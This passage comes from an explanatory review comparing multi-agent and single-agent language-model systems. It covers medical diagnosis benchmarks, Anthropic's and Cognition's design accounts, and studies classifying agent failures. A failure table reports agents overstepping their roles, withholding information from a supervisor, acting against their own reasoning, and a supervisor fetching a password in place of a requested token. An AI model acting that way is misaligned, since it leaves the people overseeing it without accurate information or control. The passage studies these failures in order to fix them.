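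#### Is it a multi-agent system?

Nori and colleagues published a full transcript for a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swollen legs. After three rounds of questions, the system lists three possible diagnoses, led by an immune disorder, IgG4-related disease. In the same message, Dr. Test-Chooser adds cheap blood tests, Dr. Challenger points out that bone involvement would favour a different disease, and Dr. Stewardship approves the order. The IgG4 level comes back normal, and in its next message the system moves that disease to third place and orders a biopsy.

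If one model writes all the parts in one message, as the transcript suggests, the panel is a single agent by Kim, Gu and colleagues' definition, because the doctors have no separate contexts and send each other no messages. Two of the variants are closer to multi-agent systems. One tracks the budget with a separate model call, and the other uses several panels, which resembles the independent architecture.

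Later work often still classes MAI-DxO as a multi-agent system. *GraphDx* (2026), for example, uses it as a baseline and describes it as multi-agent collaboration. Despite this label, the results from the version without a budget are better evidence for giving one agent a well-organised procedure than for using five agents.

#### The comparison with doctors

The panel is best known for diagnosing cases more accurately than physicians. In the 2025 study, 21 generalists from the United States and Britain correctly diagnosed 20% of the newest cases without a search engine. *Science* published the work in October 2026, and Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that the tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), doctors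 now scored 22% without reference works and 36% with them. On a set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

In 2025, o3 alone also scored far above the doctors, so most of the system's lead over them does not depend on the panel. Microsoft did not compare the system with teams of human specialists. It plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to compare the system's assessments with those of physicians.

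### MedAgentBoard: teams, single models and conventional methods

*MedAgentBoard* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared published teams, including MDAgents, with a single language model given various prompts and with "conventional methods", mostly smaller models trained for one task. Many medical studies leave out these conventional methods, although hospitals could use them at little cost. Most of the teams' agents ran on DeepSeek-V3, with a Qwen model to read images.

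The tasks were answering medical questions (some about images), rewriting research in plain language, predicting patient outcomes from hospital records, and analysing data. The table shows the best result from each kind of method on some of the first three. AUROC measures how well a method ranks patients by risk, where 50 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect.

| Test | Conventional method | Single language model | Team |
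|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing-exam questions (MedQA) | 36.6% | 89.9% | 85.3% |
| Multiple-choice questions on research abstracts | 70.4% | 83.4% | 83.9% |
| Open questions on research abstracts | None | 91.2% | 81.7% |
| Multiple-choice questions on pathology images | 91.4% | 74.5% | 75.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions on radiology images | 89.1% | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| Plain-language summaries, overlap with a reference text | 42.2% | 35.6% | 34.3% |
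| Deaths in hospital, intensive-care records (AUROC) | 94.3 | 86.0 | 82.9 |

The teams clearly beat the single models in only one row, radiology images, where the conventional method still scored 12 points higher than the best team. On the two image tests, a small model trained on labelled medical images did far better than any team of general models. The scores for plain-language summaries deserve less weight because they are higher when the wording is close to the reference text, and the conventional models had learned to imitate that wording.

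The results on hospital deaths show why a comparison between a team and a single model has to use the same base model. The best team, built on DeepSeek-V3, scored 82.9, compared with 76.9 for DeepSeek-V3 alone. GPT-4o alone scored 86.0, so switching models helped more than adding agents.

In this retest, MDAgents scored 78.8% on MedQA, about the same as DeepSeek-V3 answering directly (77.5%) and 11 points below the same model reasoning step by step and voting over several attempts. In the original study, MDAgents scored almost five points higher than that method on GPT-4. The original study's small sample (50 questions, compared with 200 in the retest), the change of model, and Zhu and colleagues' adaptation of the design to their own setup could all have contributed to the difference.

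#### The task where teams did better

The fourth task used 100 questions about two sets of hospital records. Some required only a calculation, while others required training a predictive model, drawing a chart or writing a report. Three general-purpose agent frameworks and DeepSeek-V3 on its own did the task.

The frameworks produced usable results more often than the single model. In building predictive models from records of Chinese Covid patients, the framework OpenManus got 5 of 12 tasks right and the single model got 1. On American intensive-care records, the single model got none of 13 right, and in 7 of them it had not saved the predictive model it trained. A third framework, Owl, did little better than the single model at modelling and worse at simple data extraction. On extraction from the American records, the single model got 10 of 12 tasks right, matching the best framework.

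In Zhu and colleagues' fourth task, the multi-agent frameworks could run their code, read the errors and try again, whereas the single model only wrote a program from a description of the data. Any agent that ran its own code would notice a mistake like a missing file, even working alone. *Ascent* (2026) found a similar effect with newer models on questions about clinical records, where agents that used tools were 26.7 points more accurate on average than a fixed pipeline without an agent loop. The fourth task is therefore better evidence for letting a model use tools than for dividing the work.

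### Does a role name add expertise?

Doctor agents that run on one base model all have the same training, as do the three sub-agents in Google's prototype. The instruction "you are a cardiologist" may bring out knowledge the model would otherwise omit and make its answers more varied, but it cannot supply a fact the model never learned. If the base model wrongly classes a drug as safe in pregnancy, the obstetrician agent is likely to make the same mistake.

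Nori and colleagues argue that language models beat doctors because the best models combine a generalist's range with a specialist's depth, whereas no one doctor can master all of medicine, which is why it is divided into specialties. If so, specialist agents that all run on one such model each already have the knowledge that the team divides among them.

Research on role prompts in general is mixed. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) describes earlier studies in which roles improved reasoning and one, by Zheng and colleagues, in which they did not reliably improve factual answers. In the MedQA result above, several attempts by one model with no role scored 89.9%, while the best team with roles scored 85.3%. The gap is only about nine questions, but the result gives no sign that the roles supplied missing knowledge.

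In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) tested panels on much newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. For each of 190 published cases, a model chose one to five specialist roles and wrote a separate opinion in each. It then merged the opinions into a report, which every role reviewed and voted on for up to five rounds. An automated rater calibrated against physicians' ratings scored the results. The panel's report scored higher than the main specialist's opinion on all five criteria that applied to both, with the largest gains in ranking the patient's problems, keeping to the facts and reasoning coherently. The choice of model affected the scores more than the format of the reports did.

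So a panel can improve on the first opinion of one of its members. But the panel writes its report after several more opinions and rounds of review, and the study did not give a single agent without a role the same number of drafts and reviews. In their survey of medical agents, Bokov and colleagues acknowledge that extra computation can explain a team's lead and that a role label does not prove specialist competence.

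#### Which models gain from a panel

Other recent studies disagree about whether strong or weak models benefit more. *ClinicalAgents* (2026) reports gains over a single model with all four base models it tried, including GPT-5.2. The weakest model gained the most, which fits what Nori and colleagues found. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) found nearly the opposite. In one group of patients, dividing the work among specialists raised the largest model's scores by 3 to 5 points and lowered those of the small Ministral-3-14B by 3 to 18.

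The difference may come from who designed the team. People wrote MAI-DxO's roles, with advice from physicians, so even a weak model had a good procedure to follow. In the epilepsy system, the model had to create the specialist roles and write their prompts, and the small models often did this badly.

Models that reason before answering may gain less from multi-agent designs. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Interpreting Multivariate Physiological Time Series* (2026) found that, on emergency department data, these models often gave less relevant explanations when the work was split among agents. It concludes that agents help most when they supply something the model lacks, such as an explicit calculation, and least when they repeat reasoning a strong model already does.

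### What different models, tools and records would add

A team could hold more expertise than one model if its members really were different. The easiest way to arrange this is to mix general models, which produced uneven results in MedAgentBoard. ReConcile, a team that combined DeepSeek-V3 with two Qwen models, predicted deaths among the Covid patients better than DeepSeek-V3 alone (93.6 against 89.7), while the teams that used only DeepSeek-V3 did no better than the model alone. On the licensing-exam questions, however, ReConcile scored 78.0%, well behind the best same-model team.

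Models trained on different data are closer to a hospital's specialists. The image tests show that a trained radiology or pathology model can have a lot of knowledge that a general one lacks. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) combines such models with a general language model and a human clinician, and reports results as good as or better than those of large medical models that cost far more to develop. This system divides the work according to real differences in knowledge. But the general model could also call the specialist models as tools, which would leave the system with a single language-model agent.

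Tools give an agent access to more information, but they don't always improve its answers much. Search made the knowledge agent in Google's prototype much better at citing sources but barely better at exams. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenManus, an agent system with web browsing and code, on Meta's Llama-4. In simulated consultations, Llama-4 alone diagnosed 51.4% of cases correctly and the best version of the agent system 60.3%, a gain that was not statistically significant and took nearly 12 times as many tokens. On hard exam questions, the system scored 30.3% against 23.2% for Llama-4 alone, a statistically significant gain that took about a hundred times as many tokens. GPT-4.1 without any agents scored 28.8%.

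*MDIA* (2026) roughly separates the gain from equipping one agent better from the gain from using several agents. On 525 cases from HealthBench Professional, which tests answers to clinicians' questions, plain Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.438. The single-agent version of the MDIA system scored 0.578, and a later multi-agent version, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.617. Most of the improvement over the plain model therefore came before the work was divided among agents. The two MDIA versions may differ in other ways, and their margins of error overlap.

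Separate agents can help with processing records even if they all have the same knowledge. *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* compared a single agent handling a whole batch of small clinical jobs, such as finding a fact in a record or working out a dose, with an orchestrator that gave each job to its own worker. With 5 jobs, the single agent got 73.1% right and the team 90.6%. With 80 jobs, the single agent fell to 16.6% and the team to 65.3%, and the team used up to 65 times fewer tokens. The team did better because each worker had only one job in its context, so the workers did not need to be specialists. This advantage matters to a hospital processing many patients' records, but much less to a panel discussing one patient.

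## Anthropic's research system and Cognition's case against multi-agent designs

The agents that processed hospital records in batches did well because each had only its own job in its context. Anthropic built a research assistant on the same principle and described it in June 2025. One day earlier, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published an article called *Don't Build Multi-Agents*.

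Anthropic and Cognition were building for different kinds of work, so they disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. Anthropic's sub-agents look things up, while Cognition's agent changes code, and both companies thought coding was a poor fit for a team of agents. Their positions have since moved closer, with Anthropic advising builders to start with one agent and Cognition running several kinds of team. Neither company's account compares a team with a single agent given the same resources, so their experience is a better guide to which work to divide than to whether a team performs better.

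### How the research system answers a question

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) covers Research, a feature that lets Claude search the web, a user's Google Workspace files and other connected services. An orchestrator, which Anthropic calls the lead agent, runs each investigation:

1. The lead agent works out an approach and saves its plan to a memory outside its context. If the context grows past 200,000 tokens, the program cuts it short, and the plan has to survive.
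2. It writes a brief for each sub-agent, covering one part of the question.
3. The sub-agents search at the same time, each in its own context. After every result, a sub-agent judges how good the source is, looks for gaps and writes its next query accordingly.
4. Each sub-agent returns a condensed version of what it found. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether to send out more sub-agents.
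5. When the lead agent has enough, it writes the report. A separate citation agent then matches the claims in the report to places in the source documents.

A sub-agent might read dozens of pages and return a few paragraphs, so the lead agent can draw on far more text than would fit in its own context. However, the lead agent never sees those pages and has to rely on the summary.

### What the 90.2% measures

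On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This is almost certainly a relative gain. If the single agent had scored 40 out of 100, the team would have scored about 76. Anthropic doesn't report the scores or the number of questions.

In Anthropic's example, the systems had to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided the list among its agents and found the answers, while the single agent failed after slow, sequential searches. This task suits a multi-agent system especially well because an agent can look up one company's board without knowing anything about the others.

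The multi-agent system also had more tokens to use. In Anthropic's data, an agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. By those figures, a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent.

In Anthropic's own analysis of results on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the total to 95%. Anthropic concludes that teams of agents do better chiefly because they can put more tokens into a question.

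Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's split, that conclusion implies that most of the gain comes from the larger token budget and little from coordination. Anthropic argues that a single agent cannot easily use that many tokens because its context fills up. In a blog note, Willison (2025), a software developer who had doubted that several agents were worth the trouble, gives the same reason for changing his mind. He thinks the main benefit is getting round the 200,000-token limit. But a single agent can also get round the limit by summarising its history as it goes or by making several separate attempts, and Anthropic reports no test of a single agent that does either.

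The BrowseComp figures show that runs with more tokens tended to score higher, which does not prove that extra tokens would help on any given question. Anthropic also found that moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token limit did. A builder on a fixed budget may therefore gain more from a better model than from more agents, as MedAgentBoard found for predicting hospital deaths.

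### Fifty sub-agents for a simple question

Early versions of Research often wasted their larger budget. The lead agent started as many as 50 sub-agents for a simple question. Agents searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, kept going after they had enough, and distracted one another with updates.

Vague briefs caused much of the waste. When sub-agents were told only to "research the semiconductor shortage", for example, one investigated the 2021 car chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic now has the lead agent include an objective, an answer format, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of the task in each brief. It also added rules to the prompt on how much effort to spend on a question.

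| Question | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| A simple fact | 1 | 3 to 10 |
| A direct comparison | 2 to 4 sub-agents | 10 to 15 each |
| Complex research | More than 10 sub-agents | No set number |

By these rules a comparison may use up to 60 tool calls, at least six times the allowance for a simple fact.

Anthropic also changed the prompt so that agents begin with short, broad queries and then narrow down, because they had tended to write long, specific ones that returned little. Human testers noticed that the agents preferred websites written to rank highly in search engines over academic papers and expert blogs, a problem the automated tests had missed, so Anthropic added rules on source quality. It also had an agent test a badly described tool dozens of times and rewrite the description. Later agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. Starting three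 to five sub-agents at once, each with several tool calls running in parallel, cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

Apart from those two savings, Anthropic does not report how much each change helped. Most of the changes are to prompts and tools and would also help a single agent. Only the briefs and the limit on sub-agents fix problems caused by dividing the work among agents.

Newer models still have these problems. The orchestrator in *Lost in Delegation* also wrote a bad brief when it sent its sub-agent to look for a film instead of a book. In 2026 GitHub described a similar problem in its coding assistant, Copilot CLI. When asked for a simple change, it could start a helper agent, wait for the helper to search the code, and stall, which turned one step into three.

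Anthropic also described a weakness it had not yet fixed. The lead agent waited for a whole batch of sub-agents to finish before doing anything else, so it could not redirect a sub-agent that had gone off track, and one slow search held up the rest. The sub-agents also could not compare findings.

### Cognition's argument for a single agent

*Don't Build Multi-Agents*, by Cognition's co-founder and chief product officer Walden Yan, starts from "context engineering", which means building a system that automatically gives a model the information it needs at each step. *Cognition / Devin*, a guide to the company's methods, sets out two principles that Yan derives from this idea.

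Cognition argues that agents should share their full context, including the record of what each has done, because a message describing a sub-task leaves out the decisions that led to it. It also argues that "actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results". For example, an agent that draws a game character decides the character's size, colours and style of movement, whether or not anyone asked it to.

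Yan's example, which he used again in the session recorded in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), is building a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird, in which a bird flies between green pipes. An orchestrator assigns the background to one sub-agent and the bird to another. The first misreads its task and builds something like the scenery of Super Mario Bros. The second makes a bird that looks wrong for the game and moves incorrectly. The orchestrator then has to combine two pieces that do not fit together.

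Floyd points out in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* that the design still fails, though less obviously, when both sub-agents see the original request. Both now know they are making Flappy Bird, but neither can see the other's work, so the bird and the background come out in different visual styles. The request did not specify a style, so each sub-agent had to choose one. A better brief would have helped only if the orchestrator had foreseen that choice.

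Yan therefore recommends one agent that works through the task in order, so every action takes account of all the earlier ones. When the work outgrows the context window, a separate model compresses the history into its main events and decisions, and the agent continues from the summary. He warns that this is hard to do well, and Cognition trained a smaller model for the job.

Yan's argument misses that a summary of the agent's own history is also a handoff, from the agent to its later self, and can lose a decision just as a message to a sub-agent can. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* traced most of the loss at handoff to summaries made from earlier summaries, which an agent would produce if it compressed its history repeatedly. Yan's design reduces the number of handoffs on a long task but does not eliminate them. It is also slow on work that could run in parallel.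 The Flappy Bird case is an illustration, with no measurements behind it.

### Dividing reading and dividing writing

*How and when to build multi-agent systems*, by LangChain, which makes software for building agents, reconciles the two accounts by arguing that reading is easier to divide among agents than writing. If two search agents return different dates for the same event, the lead agent can compare them or have them checked. But when two coding agents choose different formats for the same date, the program may not run, and someone has to find the cause.

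Research follows this approach, since its sub-agents only gather material and the lead agent writes the report alone. Anthropic also warned that teams of agents are poorly suited to tasks in which every agent needs the same context or there are many dependencies between agents, and gave coding as its example. Yan did not object to sub-agents that only answer questions. He approved of how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, used them at the time to look things up for the main agent, which still wrote all the code.

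Reading involves unstated decisions too. The brief for the semiconductor sub-agents left the period open, so each chose one. This led to a duplicated search and a gap in coverage, which cost money but can be fixed with another search. Reading mistakes do the most harm when the orchestrator cannot see them, for instance when a sub-agent misreports a page.

The companies disagree more about the solution than about the problem. Yan would give every agent the full record. Anthropic instead gives sub-agents precise briefs and lets them save large outputs, such as code or a data table, to a shared file store and send back only a reference, so the orchestrator doesn't have to restate the result. In the *AOrchestra* experiment, selected context worked better than the full context, which supports Anthropic's approach, at least for looking up facts.

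### What Cognition revised

Cognition began selling a multi-agent product nine months after Yan's article. Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) introduced a main Devin that divides a large job among other Devins, each with its own virtual machine, browser and tests. The main Devin assigns the pieces, can send corrections while the others work, settles conflicts and compiles the results. Cognition's reason for dividing the work is that a long session fills the context. The main Devin can also read the full record of what the others did, as Yan's first principle requires.

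In April 2026 Yan revised his argument on Cognition's blog, writing that "a narrower class works, where agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded". In these designs, one agent makes the changes and the others advise it. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes what Cognition learned from three arrangements.

One is a reviewer, a separate agent that reads each set of code changes Devin writes. It finds two bugs on average, and about 58% of them are severe, such as security holes or errors in logic. Cognition deliberately gives the reviewer none of Devin's history, so it has to work out what the code does from the code itself and may flag something that Devin accepted because the user had asked for it. Its short context also helps. Devin, which has the user's requests in its context, then decides which of the reported bugs to fix.

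This is an exception to the rule that agents should share everything, and it agrees with Anthropic's advice on verifiers. However, Cognition's figures do not include false alarms or the number of bugs Devin would find if it reviewed its own work from a fresh start. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) notes that a user can get a similarly unbiased review by clearing the conversation, but then loses that conversation. The benefit probably comes from the clean context, and a second agent is a convenient way to get one without discarding the first.

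Another arrangement lets a small, fast model consult a larger one when it is stuck. The results were disappointing at first because Cognition's small model, SWE-1.5, was bad at recognising when it needed help and what to ask. Passing the larger model a copy of the whole context with a broad question such as "what should I do?" worked better. Pairing two strong models, Claude and GPT, helped more clearly because each could handle the sub-tasks it was better at.

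The managed Devins are the third, and they fit Yan's new formula least well because several of them may be changing code at once. Cognition limits this risk by suggesting uses such as testing each page of an app, auditing each software package, or replacing one icon library with another in independent batches. The rule seems to be that agents may write in parallel where their choices do not have to match. Cognition still lists as unsolved how one Devin's discovery should change what the others are doing, which is the same problem as in the example of the bird and the background.

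Yan remains wary of looser designs. In Latent Space's *The Age of Async Agents*, a May 2026 podcast, he says that Cognition let its Devin agents message one another freely and got chaos, and that one manager with isolated workers is still the most practical design. He sees sub-agents that search and report back as closer to tool calls than to collaborators. He is more hopeful than he was because recent models will contradict users, and agents that have seen different evidence need that ability to settle which of them is right.

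### What Anthropic revised

Anthropic's advice has become more cautious about when to divide work among agents, though more adventurous about how to do it. Its 2025 account presented parallel work as a main strength of a team of agents. According to ZenML's *Engineering Reliable Multi-Agent LLM Systems by Starting Simple* (2026), Anthropic now treats parallel work as an optimisation to try once the answers are correct. A builder should start with one agent on a strong model, record how it fails, and add agents only if the failures point to an overfull context, tasks that need different instructions and tools, or work that can run in parallel. The single agent also serves as the baseline for judging each addition.

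The same guidance mentions a cost that the 2025 account left out. Providers can cheaply reuse text that a model has already processed, and starting each sub-agent with a fresh context loses some of that saving.

At the same time, Anthropic has extended teams into coding, the area it had called a poor fit. Its guidance describes persistent workers, which keep their context from one task to the next. For example, one might handle the server side of an application and another the part that users see. In Claude Code, Anthropic recommends ordinary sub-agents for side tasks, such as tracing how an existing service handles logins while the main agent builds a new feature. These sub-agents cannot message one another or share a task list. Osmani's *The Code Agent Orchestra* presents Claude Code's agent teams as the answer to that limit. Agent teams address one weakness of the 2025 research system,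 in which sub-agents could not compare findings, but they also come close to the free messaging that Yan found chaotic. Anthropic's guidance includes no measurements showing that either persistent workers or agent teams perform better than one agent.

Skills offer another way to specialise. If two sub-agents differ only in their instructions, one agent can load either set when needed and keep a single context, with no handoff. Anthropic's guidance also describes using teams to maintain skills, with several agents testing changes to a skill for a newer model and reading one another's results in a shared file. Cognition's nearest equivalent is Knowledge, a store of notes that Devin retrieves when they seem relevant. Yan roughly estimates that 95% of the notes began as suggestions Devin made after a user corrected it. The hard part is choosing which of thousands of notes to load without crowding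 the context. Controlled tests are needed to determine whether a single agent with skills performs as well as a team.

### A data agent that reads and a coach that speaks

In a health assistant, the data agent mostly reads, like a sub-agent in Anthropic's Research system. The coach agent writes the reply, which is the assistant's main piece of writing.

Google's prototype gives some support for having one agent write the replies. Professionals found the full system, in which one main agent drafts each reply, much clearer than the parallel baseline, which merges three answers. The two systems also differed in other ways, so the single writer may not explain all of the difference in clarity.

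But the data agent's interpretation involves many unstated decisions. Suppose it counts the night-shift worker's sleep only between nine in the evening and nine in the morning. It reports an average of three hours, and the coach proposes an earlier bedtime. Each agent did reasonable work, but they relied on different assumptions, like the sub-agents that built the bird and the background.

Yan's original remedy would give the data agent the whole conversation and the coach the data agent's whole record. That would probably catch the mistake but fill the coach's context with code. A remedy that uses less context follows Anthropic's rules for briefs. The orchestrator tells the data agent about the night shifts, and the data agent must state in every answer the hours it counted, the dates it covered and the nights that were missing. It can save the full table to a file for the coach to open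 if something looks odd. This adds a few lines to each message and lets the coach see the choice that matters.

Besides replies, the assistant writes training plans, meal plans and a memory of the user's goals. If a nutrition agent cuts calories while a fitness agent adds long runs, each plan may be sensible on its own but the combination unsafe. Under Yan's revised rule, one agent would write the whole plan with advice from the specialists. Google Health Coach may be at risk of similar conflicts, because its fitness expert writes the training plan and its conversation agent writes the reply. A checker that compares replies with the user's records could, like Cognition's reviewer, work without seeing the conversation and let the speaking agent decide what to change.

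A question about last week's sleep lacks most of the conditions that favoured multiple agents in Research, since seven rows of a table fit easily in one context. A separate data agent makes more sense when there is a lot to read, such as a year of minute-by-minute heart rates or a large set of medical records. For ordinary questions, a single agent that can run code would avoid the handoff and most of the wait.

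## What goes wrong between agents: evidence from recorded runs

Anthropic and Cognition describe a handful of failures they saw while building teams of agents. Several research groups have collected transcripts of thousands of runs and counted the failures. In these runs, agents repeat work, leave mistakes unchecked and talk one another out of correct answers. Better prompts and structures fixed some of these failures, and better models seem to fix more than the first researchers expected. But most of the studies recorded only teams, so they cannot show how many of the failures a single agent would have avoided.

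### Fourteen types of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied seven open-source systems. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software companies, with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and tester. HyperAgent repairs bugs in existing code, and AG2 has two agents solve maths problems together. For AppWorld, a set of imitation phone apps, the researchers built a team in which a supervisor directs agents that each operate one app. Magentic-One and OpenManus are general-purpose. The systems failed at between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, but the tasks differed too much to rank the systems.

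Six experts read 150 transcripts from five of the systems and noted whatever went wrong, without a preset list of categories. The transcripts averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. Three annotators then labelled five transcripts independently, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the definitions. After three rounds, their agreement by Cohen's kappa averaged 0.88 out of 1. This process produced MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy.

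OpenAI's o1 model then used the definitions to label all 1,642 runs, about half of them programming tasks. In a check against human labels, it found 77% of the failures that people had found, and 83% of the failures it reported matched the human labels. The frequencies are therefore approximate. They add up to 100%, so each is a share of all the failures found, and one run can contain several.

| Group | Failure | Share | Example or description |
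|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeats steps | 15.7% | HyperAgent's planner begins the same analysis of a plotting bug twice |
| System design | Does not recognise when to stop | 12.4% | An agent keeps telling its partner to continue with a maths problem that lacks the information to solve it |
| System design | Breaks the task's requirements | 11.8% | Asked for a word game without a fixed word list, ChatDev writes one with a fixed list |
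| System design | Loses earlier conversation | 2.8% | An agent goes back to an earlier state of the discussion |
| System design | Oversteps its role | 1.5% | ChatDev's product chief ends a discussion without the chief executive's agreement |
| Misalignment | Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% | An agent reasons towards one step and takes another |
| Misalignment | Drifts to another task | 7.4% | Asked how much John spent, the agents work out $4,500, then answer with the $5,500 he has left |
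| Misalignment | Does not ask for clarification | 6.8% | The music agent asks for an access token, and the supervisor fetches a password |
| Misalignment | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% | An agent begins again and may lose its progress |
| Misalignment | Ignores another agent | 1.9% | An agent disregards a colleague's recommendation |
| Misalignment | Withholds information | 0.85% | The phone agent does not tell the supervisor what format a username needs, and logins keep failing |
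| Verification | Checks wrongly | 9.1% | MetaGPT's tests for a chess program leave out the limits on how most pieces move |
| Verification | Checks too little | 8.2% | The agents read "20 fish" as fish costing $20, and neither questions the total |
| Verification | Stops too early | 6.2% | A team finishes before it has met its goal, which was common in AppWorld |

System design accounts for 44% of the failures, misalignment between agents for 32% and verification for 24%. But a single agent could also misread "20 fish" or answer the wrong question about John's money. At most four of the 14 types, making up 11% of the failures, need a second agent: overstepping a role, not asking for clarification, ignoring another agent and withholding information. Dividing the work may cause some of the others too, for instance when an agent repeats a step because it cannot see that another agent has already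 done it. Cemri and colleagues did not run single agents on the same tasks, so their data cannot show which of these other failures come from dividing the work.

The figure for withheld information is probably too low, because an omission leaves no text for an annotator to find and may look like an agent ignoring or forgetting a message. *AppSci-Bench*, which could check for a specific missing field, recorded such omissions in nearly 10% of builds.

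In a comparison of successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT, faulty checking was common in both groups of runs. Agents withheld information or did not recognise when to stop only in the failed runs, and Cemri and colleagues suggest that these are the more dangerous types of failure. However, the percentages imply that agents withheld information in just one failed run of each system.

### What better prompts and structures repaired

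The researchers tried to repair two of the systems. For ChatDev, they first rewrote the role descriptions so that only senior agents could end a conversation, and told the tester to look for unusual cases. In a second version, they changed the structure so that work went back for revision until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that it satisfied the reviews or a set limit was reached.

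For AG2, the better prompt added a section on checking the answer. The new structure replaced the pair of agents with a problem solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation.

| System and test | Original | Better prompts | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, 32 programming tasks | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval coding problems | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
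| AG2 with GPT-4, maths problems | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.50% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, maths problems | 84.25% | 89.00% | 88.83% |

The largest gain, 15.6 percentage points, is five more working programs out of 32, and ChatDev still failed most of the tasks. In AG2, the team with a dedicated verifier did no better than the original pair of agents with a better prompt. With GPT-4, the verifier team's small gain over the original pair could be due to chance. Much of the improvement therefore came from clearer instructions, which a single agent could also be given.

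Cemri and colleagues conclude that such fixes are not enough. They call for deeper changes, such as more thorough verification, standard message formats and agents that gather more information when they are unsure, but did not test these.

### Debates that settle on a wrong answer

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when agents discuss a question. The study ran 7,300 tasks on eight datasets covering medicine, finance, ethics, general knowledge and code, with models from 3 billion to 120 billion parameters. In a typical debate, each agent answers alone in the first round. It then sees the others' answers, explanations and stated confidence, and can revise its own answer for up to four more rounds. If the agents still disagree, a moderator picks an answer.

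Of these runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those had lasted more than one round. A small model, GPT-5.4-nano, summarised what went wrong in each one, quoted evidence and proposed labels. The researchers used further model calls to help merge duplicate labels and group the labels into six categories: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. To test the categories, human annotators who had not seen them described the failures in 200 runs. The detailed labels covered 93.4% of what the annotators found.

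Recovery failures appeared in 94.9% of the runs that ended incorrectly. This is nearly true by definition, because a group that is still wrong after several rounds has failed to correct itself. Comparing these runs with 500 debates that ended correctly gives better evidence of which errors matter.

| Error | Share of successful debates | Share of failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in reasoning | 35% | 35% |
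| Mistakes with tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Poor coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong interpretation after a correction | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning mistakes were equally common in successful and failed runs, so success seems to depend on what the agents do after a mistake. The gaps in the last three rows are probably overstated, though, because the prompt used to label failed runs presupposed a failure, while the prompt for successful runs did not reveal the outcome.

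#### More agents or better evidence

Pitre and colleagues also changed one feature of the debates at a time and compared results on the same questions. Letting the agents retrieve evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Adding a supervisor made groups waver less between answers but did not make them more accurate, and giving the agents explicit roles had no detectable effect. For an assistant, this suggests improving what the agents can look up before deciding how many there should be.

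In the paper's data, debate helped overall. The first-round majority was right in 38.7% of debates, and the final answer was right in 55.8%. On five of the six datasets in this analysis, debate corrected a wrong majority more often than it overturned a right one. The paper emphasises, however, how often debate preserves a wrong majority. A correct minority gave way to the others in 13.5% of debates and changed the group's answer in only 5.8%.

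The exception was ethics, where accuracy fell from 70.5% for the first majority answer to 61.5% for the final answer. Accuracy rose most on medical questions, where the first majority was right in only 7% of debates, which is worse than guessing, perhaps because many agents declined to answer at first.

These gains seem to conflict with the debate results that *PACE* analysed, in which a vote on the first answers did better than the debate. In those tests, a single answer was already right 67% of the time, which left less for a debate to correct. Pitre and colleagues did not give a single agent as many tokens as a debate, so their gains may come partly from extra computation.

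#### Warnings one round ahead

Errors peaked in the second round, when agents first saw one another's answers, so the researchers tried to predict three errors one round before they began. Their predictor, a small statistical model trained on 304 debates, uses only how the answers are split, which agents changed their answers and how confident the agents say they are, without the text of the messages.

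| Error predicted | Warnings that were right | Errors caught | Accuracy | Accuracy if it never warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing too early | 60% | 69% | 66% | 56% |
| Leaving a disagreement unresolved | 52% | 70% | 58% | 55% |
| Not recovering after an agent says it does not know | 88% | 74% | 89% | 69% |

Only the last error is easy to predict, and a simple rule that warns whenever an agent declines to answer works nearly as well as the predictor. For unresolved disagreements, the predictor is hardly more accurate than giving no warnings. The researchers suggest responses to each warning, such as checking the evidence before a group agrees, but they did not test whether these responses improve the answers.

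### How one wrong statement spreads

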